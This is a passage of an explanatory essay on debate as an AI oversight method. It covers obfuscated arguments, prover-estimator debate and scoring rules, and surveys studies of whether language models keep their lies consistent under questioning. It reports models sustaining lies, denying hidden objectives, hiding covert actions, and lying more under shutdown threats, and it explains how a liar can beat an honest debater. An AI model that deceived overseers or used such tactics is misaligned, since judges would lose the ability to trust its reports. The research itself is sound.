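In the prime-number game, Bob always moves toward the error, but here the honest debater loses, on average, half of the error at every step. Barnes and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the honest debater will probably find nothing if the number of steps is much larger than log₂ of the number of errors (about 10 for a thousand errors). The trick needs a long debate, a fairly small lie and a fairly accurate way of estimating. A liar who claimed 5 million instead of 50,000 would have to state figures that the honest debater could recognise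 as absurd.

### Why a saved copy doesn't expose these liars

Cross-examination would not catch either liar. Suppose the honest debater asks a saved copy of the counting liar for its figures on all 1,024 pieces of the range. If the copy applies the same rule of thumb and the same corrections, it gives the same figures each time, and they add up to 51,000. The copy doesn't need to store the figures, because it can work out any one of them with ten rounds of estimating and correcting. The logic liar has even less to do, because its copy can affirm every claim in the tree.

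Here the opponent doesn't know where to attack, even though the liar commits to everything in its story, which is supposed to make it easier to attack. A copy that answered erratically might contradict itself, but a repeatable procedure is enough to prevent that. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues were using, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't point to a flaw in it.

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was confident that they would if there were no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest player, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The dishonest player didn't have to remember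 a false story, because the argument used standard physics that Barnes believed.

### Would the judge become suspicious?

One reply is that such arguments must look strange, as "(B implies A) implies A" certainly does. Barnes and Christiano accept this reply for another of their examples, in which a liar claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, can't be factored. The liar says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, and the honest debater can't say which claim is false without helping to factor the number. But the honest debater has a proof that a standard test detects composite numbers, and could explain to the judge that checking this proof is much easier than factoring. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, that is a good reason to trust it, whereas failing to find one in the liar's argument gives the judge little reason to believe the liar.

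They don't think this reply works in general. They say they could build obfuscated arguments indistinguishable from honest ones for every physics question they had been studying. An expert is often convinced by intuition and shortcuts that a layperson won't accept, so even an honest expert has to construct a different argument for the judge.

The judge can't identify the liar by the length of an argument either. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out, and an error in any one of many of those claims could have invalidated the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest player on a single claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

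A reader suggested that the honest debater should challenge the argument as a whole, by starting a debate about whether it is the kind in which flaws are impossible to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. After solving hundreds of problems, a physicist may feel that a certain approach makes things messy, but be unable to prove it to someone who has solved none. An argument may look suspicious to every expert and still win if none of them can explain why to the judge. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unknown how often the trick would beat a fresh and determined opponent.

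Some arguments are safe even if the opponent can only guess where a flaw is. If an argument is short, random checks will soon find even a single flaw. A long argument can also be safe if it takes many flaws to overturn its conclusion. For example, if at least 100 of 1,024 claims would have to be false, a random path would end at a false claim in about one in ten debates.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, under certain stability assumptions. Roughly, small errors in the answers to the parts must not change the answer to the whole. The logic tree is about as unstable as an argument can be, since one false claim in 1,024 reverses the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise describes the protocol as avoiding obfuscated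 arguments only for problems that divide into parts in a sufficiently stable way.

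## Do language models keep their lies consistent under questioning?

Some language models keep their lies consistent for at least a question or two, but results vary widely between models. Researchers usually count a model as lying if it gives a false answer to a question that it answers correctly when it isn't pushed to lie. They then ask further questions and record whether the model stands by the lie, though many experiments ask questions that a liar can answer without making up a false story. The models mostly lie because a prompt or special training led them to, and none learned to lie by winning debates.

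### Copies asked different questions

The experiment closest to cross-examination resembles the guessing game in which a player secretly switches words. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had a model choose an object from a short list, such as dog, cat, hamster and rabbit, and answer a few yes-or-no questions about it. They then made one copy of the conversation for each object that was still possible, and in each copy asked whether that object was the chosen one. An honest model answers yes in exactly one copy, so if the answer is no in every copy, one of those answers is false.

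GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B never denied every object when the prompt gave only the rules. When the prompt added that a "yes" would lose the game, Gemini denied every object in 1.28% of games, the highest rate of the three. When the prompt also threatened to shut down a model that lost, Gemini did so in 26.72% of games, Qwen in 42% and GPT-4o in none.

Each of these conversations contains a single denial that might be true, so the contradiction appears only when someone compares the copies. However, a model that lied to avoid losing could not stay consistent in this game, because every copy had to say no and, under the rules, one of the objects was the right one. The models also gained nothing by agreeing across copies, whereas training with cross-examination would reward agreement.

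A better test would let the model make a false claim that has a consistent story behind it, such as the wrong opening year for a railway bridge. Researchers would save the model's state at that point and ask separate copies about related details, such as ferry services, timetables and newspaper reports. They would repeat the questions after the model made a true claim, and compare how often the answers conflict in each case. No published experiment seems to have done this. *PICon* (2026) uses a suitable style of questioning, with an interrogating model asking for one connected detail after another, from an employer's name to the manager, the office and the route to work. But its subjects are models playing invented people, and they answer in one continuous interview.

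### One question after a lie

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, told models to deceive the user consistently throughout a conversation. The test had 200 trivia questions, 200 translations and 200 maths problems. When a model's first answer was a lie, the researchers gave it an unrelated task and then asked one follow-up question. The follow-up paraphrased the original question for trivia, and built on the false answer for maths and translation.

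OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, lied at first in 70.53% of cases when the instruction came in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set a model's behaviour. It lied again in 91.12% of the follow-ups, and 75.36% of those second lies were consistent with the first, so about 69% of its first lies led to a consistent second lie. GPT-4o lied less readily, but when it lied twice, as many as 87.61% of its second lies were consistent with the first.

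Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, lied in about 80% to 99% of first answers but lied again in only 7% to 8.5% of follow-ups, and about half of those second lies didn't match the first. A debate opponent could have quoted a contradiction against them nearly every time.

The models mostly went back to the truth, so they seem to have stopped following the instruction to deceive rather than lost track of a false story. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble following that instruction while also working from their earlier false answer. If that's right, the contradictions are weak evidence of how hard it is to keep a false story consistent. Training may also remove them easily, because a debater assigned a false side would lose reward each time it went back to the truth.

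It is also unclear how much of o1's inconsistency came from lying, because Vaugrante and colleagues give no matching figure for honest answers, and ordinary answers also change when questions are reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six sizes of the Qwen 3 model, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on paraphrased questions. Larger models changed their answers less often, as did models that reasoned before answering, but even the reasoning versions changed their answers often.

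(Vaugrante and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but left it out of the results. It either refused or announced what it was doing, in one case by saying that it would claim 314 + 527 = 731 and then giving the correct sum.)

### Denials and confessions

Other interrogations only ask a model whether it has lied or is hiding something, so a liar can just keep saying "no". In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), when interrogated, an ordinary model with a secret objective almost always denied having one. A version trained to report on itself often refused to give details but admitted the objective existed.

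Even a firm denial can conflict with what a model does elsewhere. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models from the Qwen family to act on a hidden belief or aim and deny it when asked. They dropped a fourteenth because it didn't lie consistently enough. One model's hidden belief was that the user was a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb. Asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. The model could easily repeat that denial, but an opponent who thought to ask for a translation could use the translation against it. The researchers produced this contradiction deliberately by training the model to use its hidden belief, and a model trained to win debates might learn to avoid it.

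Confessions are unreliable too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measured how often 14 models confessed, each with a different implanted quirk. The rate varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model with no such quirk also "confessed" to a goal, whose details came mostly from the question. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Telling FIBS* that two models can give the same denial when only one is lying, so a judge who reads only the words can't tell which one is lying.

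Older models also usually maintained their lies under questioning. In December 2024, the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that o1, after acting covertly in a test, kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported the earliest detailed figures in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They asked models that had just lied 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?", and reset the conversation to just after the lie before each one. GPT-3.5 maintained its lies more than 80% of the time, and more than 90% when the prompt had it think privately about the lie first.

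In the same study, Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 to lie, and the result matters more for debate. A version trained on single false answers stood by its lies 47% of the time. Another version, trained on conversations that included one follow-up question and an answer defending the lie, stood by its lies every time. But standing by an answer wouldn't help with questions about the ferry.

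Other ways of questioning GPT-3.5 did draw out contradictions. If a user chatted about the ethics of lying, or told the model it could stop lying, it often gave the true answer when asked the original question again, but it never admitted to having lied. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a user who doesn't know the truth then has two conflicting answers, and that the model can often give a plausible explanation for the conflict.

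### Hidden-role games

In games such as Werewolf, some players must lie about a secret role while the others question them. These games seem well suited to testing whether lies stay consistent, but most studies have used them to measure something else. *WOLF* (2025) notes that the best-known version for language models, Werewolf Arena, recorded who won and who was eliminated, but not which statements were lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) cautions that the cues it takes from earlier deception research haven't been shown to measure deception by language models.

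The clearest remark on consistency comes from a playbook that GPT-5-mini wrote for itself for these games in *SocialGym* (2026). Its advice is to settle on a persona before telling any lies, because small details "are cheaper to invent and easier to keep than grand fabrications", and to reuse one excuse everywhere instead of making up new ones under pressure. Like the false trip to the library, such lies require little invention. The model did better with the playbook, but the notes also cover persuasion and detecting other liars, so the gain may have little to do with consistency.

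Not every model tries to keep its role secret. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) quotes a game between "Truthers" and "Liars" in which two players directly questioned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it told everyone it was on the Liars' side. Qwen2.5-72B, which led the Truthers, claimed to be a Liar to win the Liars over.

### Invented facts

Contradictions are much better documented when a model hasn't learned the answer and makes one up. A model asked ten times for the birthplace of an obscure painter may name six different towns. If it has learned the birthplace, it will usually name the same town each time. Several methods for detecting made-up answers rely on this difference. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. SelfCheckGPT looks for disagreement between repeated answers, and semantic entropy measures how widely the answers vary in meaning rather than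 wording. A model that lies deliberately needn't vary like this, since it has the true answer and can settle on one false alternative.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) used questioning instead of repetition. One model made a factual claim, and a second model (or the same one with a different prompt) asked it an average of six or seven questions about connected facts before judging whether the claim was correct. The method caught more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of its false claims, depending on the set of questions.

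This is encouraging for cross-examination, but the models under questioning weren't trying to protect a lie. Some of the claims were ones that Cohen and colleagues had asked a model to make false, and the examiner rejected between 66% and 98% of these in a single examination. But they then told the model only to answer questions about its claim, not to defend it, so an honest answer to the next question was often enough to expose the false claim.

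In about 80% of the cases where the examiner wrongly accepted a claim, the model it was questioning had also given false answers. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each. The model's two false statements are consistent with each other because both are true of a cube. Cohen and colleagues suspect that models sometimes hold whole sets of wrong facts that fit together. A deliberate liar could also stay consistent by describing a real thing under the wrong name.

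### Detecting lies without a contradiction

Follow-up questions can reveal a lie even when the answers don't contradict anything. Pacchiardi and colleagues built a detector from 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying in general, some were plain factual questions, and others were nonsense, such as whether blob fish can dance ballet. A simple statistical model learned which patterns of answers tended to follow a lie.

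The detector's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was nearly perfect on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell. It scored 0.76 on lies told in role-play, such as when the model played a salesperson hiding a dog breed's health problems. When the model lied by agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion, the score fell to 0.42. Giving the detector the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves raised that to 0.74.

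The detector's score closely followed how likely the model was to lie again (correlations of 0.84 to 0.96), so the detector may pick up a general readiness to lie. It doesn't seem to rely on the liar struggling. A debater that lied about one claim and answered everything else honestly might give it a much weaker signal.

Cooney and colleagues tested newer models with a follow-up-question detector and three others. When prompts told 31 models to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. The 13 models trained to hide something were much harder to catch. On these, the follow-up-question detector and an older probe that reads a model's internal activations scored 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. A second model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to check the hidden beliefs.

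### Capability and reasoning

Reasoning seems to help a model keep up a lie. GPT-3.5 maintained its lies more often when it could reason privately before answering. A few unrelated questions sometimes made it stop lying, but only when it couldn't reason privately. The strong results for o1 also suggest this, though o1 differs from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 in many ways besides reasoning.

Reasoning may also make a model less likely to lie in the first place. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models gave more honest recommendations when they deliberated first, and that longer deliberation was associated with more honesty. This is compatible with the previous finding, which concerns how well models maintain a lie they were prompted to tell. In debate with assigned sides, the rules determine whether a debater has to lie, so only its ability to maintain the lie matters.

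Later models can also confine their lies to one subject. When Pacchiardi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to lie about a single topic, it gave wrong answers to 72% of the questions on that topic. It also gave wrong answers to 27% of the other questions, compared with 9% when it was told to be honest. Vaugrante and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,500 questions and answers, including 300 false answers that all concerned one subject. It then deceived on 64.72% of questions about that subject and only 2.98% of the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because one study prompted its model to lie and the other trained it to. Still, a debater that confines its lies this well leaves its opponent far fewer false statements to find.

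For the newest models, most of the evidence concerns how often they deceive. *DecepEval* (2026) tried to induce deception in models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. More capable models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks, but there was a weak trend the other way in coding. In long interactions, deception rates were often too close to 100% to distinguish the models. These results don't show whether the models kept their lies consistent. A useful test would measure the gap between a model's consistency when it lies and when it is honest, and check whether that gap shrinks as models improve. Ordinary answers also become more consistent in larger models, so more consistent lies alone wouldn't show that the gap is shrinking.

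### The comparison with people

The idea that liars struggle to stay consistent comes partly from research on people. Aldert Vrij and other psychologists argue that lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent and remember details while holding back what really happened and watching how the listener reacts. Interviewers can add to that effort by asking for the events in reverse order or asking unexpected questions. In laboratory experiments, people tend to respond more slowly when they lie, and some studies have found that these interview methods help observers tell liars from truth-tellers. Critics think weak comparisons have exaggerated the benefit. A rehearsed lie, or one built mostly from real memories, may take little extra effort.

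The burden on memory carries over least to language models, because a model can reread its whole transcript before each answer. It doesn't have to remember which book it claimed to have borrowed from the library. A saved copy of the model can reread the transcript too, though it can't see what other copies have invented. But rereading doesn't reveal which unmentioned facts conflict with the lie, and if the model is asked about the mud on its shoes, it still has to invent a new detail that fits the others.

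*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether deception makes a model less certain about its next word, which would be one possible sign of strain. It found no consistent pattern across models. Removing everything related to that uncertainty from the models' activations hardly affected the probes that detect deception. The paper concludes that the human "cognitive load" analogy doesn't apply to current deception probes. But a model could do a lot of extra work to fit a lie to the facts and still be quite sure of its next word, so the result doesn't rule out other kinds of strain.

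## When does honest uncertainty look like inconsistency?

An honest debater's saved copies may also contradict each other under cross-examination, because the debater isn't sure of the answer. If the judge treats every contradiction as a sign of lying, honest debaters will lose some debates for having doubts, and training will reward them for hiding those doubts.

### When honest copies disagree

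Suppose an honest debater thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and its opponent asks two saved copies of it for a yes or a no. Each copy independently answers at random, with a 60% chance of saying yes, much as a language model samples its next word. Both copies say yes 36% of the time and both say no 16% of the time. They contradict each other the other 48% of the time.

The opponent can improve on this by using all ten or so attempts that Barnes and colleagues allow. A debater that is 60% sure will give both answers at least once in ten attempts more than 99% of the time. Even one that is 98% sure will say no at least once about 18% of the time.

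An honest debater could avoid looking inconsistent by always giving the likelier answer. Its copies would then agree, but they would say "yes" as firmly at 60% confidence as at 99%. A training game that rewards agreement seems likely to encourage this rounding, which makes a debater more consistent but less honest.

One reader of the write-up suggested a stricter version of the team game for human players, in which a challenger puts the same yes-or-no question to a debater and to the absent teammate, and wins outright if their answers differ. The same reader noticed that the challenger could exploit honest doubt by asking something obscure and irrelevant, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there. Two honest teammates might well answer differently. Another reader said the comparison should depend on meaning, so that "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer. That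 solves the problem of different wording, but the teammates could still disagree about the tree.

Some of these traps disappear under the later rules that Barnes and Christiano describe, where debaters argue over which of two answers is better rather than whether a claim is true. An honest debater asked whether the king of France is bald can then reply that France has no king, which is a better answer than yes or no.

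Debaters can also state probabilities under these rules. Two copies that both say "60%" agree completely, although neither is sure. But getting a reliable number out of a model is a separate problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sampling several answers or reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. If the true probability is 60%, ten sampled answers will give exactly 60% only about a quarter of the time, so a judge who relied on sampling would have to tolerate a fair amount of disagreement between honest copies.

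### Scoring a stated probability

Once debaters state probabilities, someone has to decide which probability was better. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the win goes to the debater whose estimate turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Training a debater to win as often as possible would therefore teach it to exaggerate.

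Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, a reward for stated probabilities that is highest on average when they match one's real beliefs. Training then has to maximise the average score instead of the number of wins. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater scores the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be the case. The honest debater's average lead is

0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ −0.020 + 0.106 ≈ 0.086 nats,

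where a nat is the unit of the score when the logarithms are natural ones. In 49 debates out of 50, the honest debater falls behind by about 0.02. In the fiftieth the claim is false, and the honest debater gains about 5.3, because it gave that outcome 200 times as much probability as its opponent did. If the real chance is 98%, no false figure can beat 98% on average.

But almost all of this advantage comes from rare events. A run of 34 debates has about an even chance of containing no false claim, and a model trained only on a run without one would learn to exaggerate.

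A scoring rule also requires someone to decide whether the claim was true, and in a debate the judge does this. A debater scored against the judge's verdict does best by stating the probability that the judge will accept the claim. The judge must get such claims right for this to match the probability that the claim is true.

### One wrong step in a hundred

Uncertainty causes more trouble in an obfuscated argument. Suppose a liar gives a 100-step argument whose conclusion follows only if every step is right. The honest debater knows that exactly one step is wrong but not which one, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being right. A judge who treats the steps as independent will multiply these figures, get 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and conclude that the argument has a 37% chance of being sound, even though the honest debater knows it is unsound.

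The judge was wrong to multiply the hundred separate figures of 99%, because the chance that every step is right depends on how often steps fail together. It could be as low as 0, if no two steps ever fail together, or as high as 99%, if the steps only fail all at once.

Barnes and Christiano discuss a smaller case, in which the honest debater knows that the liar's claims A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. Giving each claim a 50% probability leaves out the most important thing the debater knows. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters answer each question assuming that the opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest debater then gives A a 50% probability, and gives B 0% if A is true.

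With 100 steps, the first still gets 99/100. If it is right, the error must be among the other 99, so the second step gets 98/99. The 99th step gets 1/2 and the last gets 0. Multiplying these conditional figures is legitimate, and gives

99/100 × 98/99 × 97/98 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0.

The philosopher David Makinson described a similar predicament in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). A writer checks every statement in their long book and believes each one, but says in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes, since long books always do. These beliefs all seem reasonable, but they can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is right, the preface is wrong.

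The honest debater is in the author's position. Asked yes or no about each of a hundred steps, it says yes every time, then says the argument fails. Those 101 answers can't all be true. The liar says yes to every step and to the conclusion, and never contradicts itself. So a judge who looks only for contradictions will side with the liar.

Probabilities remove the contradiction, because being 99% sure of each statement is compatible with being certain that one of them is wrong. But they don't help the judge find the wrong one. The honest debater gives the last step a probability of 0 only on the assumption that the first 99 are right. A judge who looks at the last step alone will find it correct 99 times out of 100. To test the conditional claim, the judge would have to check the other 99 steps, which the debate was supposed to make unnecessary. The order is also arbitrary, since any step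 would get the 0 if the debaters took it last.

A dishonest debater can use the same figures against a sound argument. It says that one of the honest debater's 100 steps is wrong, that it can't tell which, and that the conditional probabilities run from 99/100 down to 0. The judge checks one step and finds nothing wrong, which would almost certainly happen whether or not one of the steps was wrong. The two debaters could even agree that each step is 99% likely to be correct and disagree only about whether the errors would occur together, which checking a single step can't settle.

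The judge also has to make very fine distinctions. In the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the largest disagreement over any final claim was roughly 100% against 96%. Suppose the honest debater says 99.99% and the liar says 96%. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who scored them by its own opinion would have to be more than 99.3% sure of the claim for the honest debater to score higher. Few people can reliably tell 99% from 99.5% on a physics question they have just seen.

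### Asking the opponent only for estimates

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives the doubtful debater an easier job. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are and doesn't have to find the flaw.

Suppose the prover, Alice, claims that a new drug works, and the estimator, Bob, gives this a 70% chance. Alice says whether 70% is too low, too high or about right, and lists subclaims that would together settle whether the drug works. Bob then gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities form a joint distribution, which also determines all the conditional probabilities, so Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false without saying which.

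The protocol next checks whether Bob's new figures fit his old one. It draws one combination at random from his distribution and works out whether the drug claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If Alice said that 70% was too low, she receives this number minus 0.7. If she said it was too high, she receives 0.7 minus the number. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If Bob's new figures imply 90%, Alice gains 0.2 on average by saying "too low", but if they imply 70%, she gains nothing on average whichever she says.

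Alice then picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for it. In the last round, the judge's own answer replaces the random draw. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so that an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost earlier.

The protocol still checks for consistency, but it allows for uncertainty. A single draw is always 0 or 1, so it never equals 0.7, just as a single "yes" never expresses 60% confidence. Because the protocol compares the draws with the stated probability, these differences cancel out over many debates, and Bob is penalized only if his figures are inconsistent.

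These rules change the outcome for the argument with 100 steps. Bob can consistently say that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be right, because he says exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the one. Suppose Alice picks a step and claims that 99% is too low, and the judge checks that step. If she is lying and doesn't know where the error is, she gains 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, averaging zero. If all 100 steps are right and Bob is only pretending to have doubts, she gains 0.01 every time. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases, but over many debates the rewards favour whoever is honest.

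Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any way a dishonest Alice splits up her argument, some Bob who uses not much more computation than she does can give probabilities that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. She therefore can't reliably say where he is wrong or in which direction. An honest Alice can still earn a known minimum reward if she can answer every subclaim and her argument meets the paper's definition of stability.

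The guarantee is about averages over many questions, so the judge can't use it to decide who is right in a particular debate. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It builds him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure. Ordinary training would have to find such a Bob another way, and it didn't lead to truthful debate in Guan and Hou's small trial.

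The method is also practical only when each level has few subclaims. The proof allows Bob an amount of computation that grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, because he has to cover every combination. That is manageable for three or four subclaims but infeasible for 100, so Alice would have to divide a long argument into small groups of subclaims over several levels.

### How fragile can an argument be?

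The stability assumption limits how much doubt about the main claim can build up from small doubts about its subclaims. Suppose every subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, with the errors arranged in the most damaging way possible. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, so a small ρ means the argument is robust.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most published studies of a drug show that it works. Two thirds of the studies do. To overturn that majority, flaws would have to flip a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of the total. If errors always affect a random quarter of the favourable studies at once, each of those studies has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the majority is certain to be overturned. The main claim is four times as likely to be wrong as any one favourable study,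 so ρ is 4.

For the argument with 100 steps, ρ is 100. A 1% doubt about each step can make the conclusion certainly false, as the honest debater described.

Training takes longer when ρ is larger, because a protocol with d levels needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before honesty earns a noticeable advantage. Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims at each of five levels. Picking subclaims at random would find a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With a ρ of 4 at every level, prover-estimator debate needs roughly a thousand. But if every subclaim has to be right, ρ is 10 and the advantage over random picking disappears. Splitting 100 steps into halves doesn't help either. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but it takes seven levels to reach a single step, so the protocol needs on the order of 2⁷, or 128, debates.

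An honest prover with a valid but delicate proof therefore does badly. Bob can give slightly low probabilities to many of the proof's steps, and the protocol then rejects the proof because it can't distinguish it from an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety. The protocol returns no answer to such questions, so it won't be very useful if they are common.

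In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain stability less formally, saying that someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with about 95%. Beth Barnes replied that this rules out any argument in which errors build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. She admired the technical work but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. The definition has since changed. The first version of the main theorem wrongly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities instead of the plain probability of each subclaim. The two can differ greatly, as with the last of the 100 steps, which has a plain probability of 99% and a conditional probability of 0. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, so it doesn't strictly exclude Barnes's proofs, but it gives them no advantage over random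 checks.

Independent evidence is the main way to make an argument stable. If three pieces of evidence are each 90% reliable and fail independently, at least two of them will be right 97% of the time. If all three come from the same flawed survey, that chance stays at 90%. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can tell independent evidence from evidence that shares a source. Barnes thought the honest players in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, so some of their defeats may have come from poor tactics. For mathematics, where every step of a proof matters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters write proofs that a computer can check, and keeping prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

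A biased judge can also force an honest estimator to be inconsistent. The commenter Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people always rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to exploit this bias. Bob then loses either for disagreeing with the judge or, if he copies the judge, for giving inconsistent probabilities. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue, and said that some protocols might withstand some kinds of bias.

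### How judges treat confidence

Outside these formal games, people usually find a confident speaker more believable, which puts a debater who says "98%" at a disadvantage. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang, Ren and colleagues found that the people whose ratings are used to train language models were biased against answers expressing uncertainty. AI judges seem to have a similar bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee, Hwang, Kim and colleagues found that several models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, tended to rate an answer lower when it contained phrases expressing doubt. Neither study used debates, where an opponent could point out that the other side is overconfident.

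*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge testimony. When part of a witness's testimony proved wrong, a witness who had been confident about that part lost more credibility than one who had been unsure. After the error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible. The researchers think people judge a witness's calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy.

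This should help an honest debater whenever the opponent's confident claim turns out to be false before the judge decides. It doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because nobody finds the error. A later paper, *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), by Sah, Moore and MacCoun, supports this distinction. When people could see how accurate advisers had been, they gave low ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to check confident advisers.

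Honest doubt is only useful if debaters know roughly how likely they are to be wrong, and language models often don't. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen held 60 policy debates between ten models and had each model privately state its chance of winning after every round. The average should have been 50%, since the two sides' chances must add up to 100%, but it started at 72.9% and rose to about 83% by the last round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance. Even when models debated identical copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates rose to 57.1%.

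These figures are about winning rather than truth, and a model might be more realistic about whether a claim is true than about its own performance. Still, it would be hard to treat such a debater's stated probabilities as careful beliefs. Training with a proper scoring rule should reduce overconfidence on questions that someone can settle, but the improvement is less certain to carry over to the questions debate is meant for, where nobody can simply look up the answer.

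## Is honest reporting the simplest policy for training to find?

Honest reporting may well be the simplest policy for a model that only has to answer questions, but the case is weaker for a model that has to win debates, because the skills it needs to win also make lying easy.

The simplicity argument assumes that a model already has beliefs before debate training begins. The model needs only a short rule for putting those beliefs into words to report them honestly. Lying requires the same beliefs and rule plus a way to choose something false to say, so honesty has the shorter description and training should find it first.

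There is decent evidence that language models represent whether many simple statements are true. But debate is meant for hard questions, and a model may have no settled belief about those. In that case, it can honestly report only its uncertainty.

The rule for putting beliefs into words may also be longer than it sounds. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said about their own behaviour with what they did. When researchers described a situation and asked a model directly how it would behave, its answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with its actual behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Asking the model to compare two situations raised this to 0.22, though the models seemed to be right mostly about AI assistants in general. They also understated their harmful behaviour. These results are some evidence against the idea that models can easily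 report what they know, but perhaps the models have no accurate beliefs about themselves to report, and they might still accurately report beliefs about other things, such as a bridge.

### What a winning debater needs anyway

Whether lying needs extra machinery depends on which honest policy we compare it with. A plain reporter, which just states its beliefs, is much simpler than an honest debater that argues well.

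| Part | Plain reporter | Honest debater that argues well | Persuasion-maximizing debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Map from beliefs into words | Yes | Yes | Mostly, to foresee which lies the opponent will expose |
| Model of the judge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search for winning statements | No | Yes, among statements it believes | Yes, among all statements |

A debater that only reported what it knew would lose a lot of debates. It might know a thousand facts about a medicine but have room for only a few, and the judge may not understand the most important ones. To choose well, a debater has to predict how the judge will react to each possible statement. Training that rewards winning will therefore teach even an honest debater to model the judge.

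After that, lying adds very little complexity to the policy. Suppose a debater believes that the medicine damages some patients' kidneys, and it has ten statements to choose from. An honest debater discards the four it doesn't believe and picks the most persuasive of the other six. A persuasion-maximizing debater picks the most persuasive of all ten. It follows one fewer rule, so its description could even be slightly shorter.

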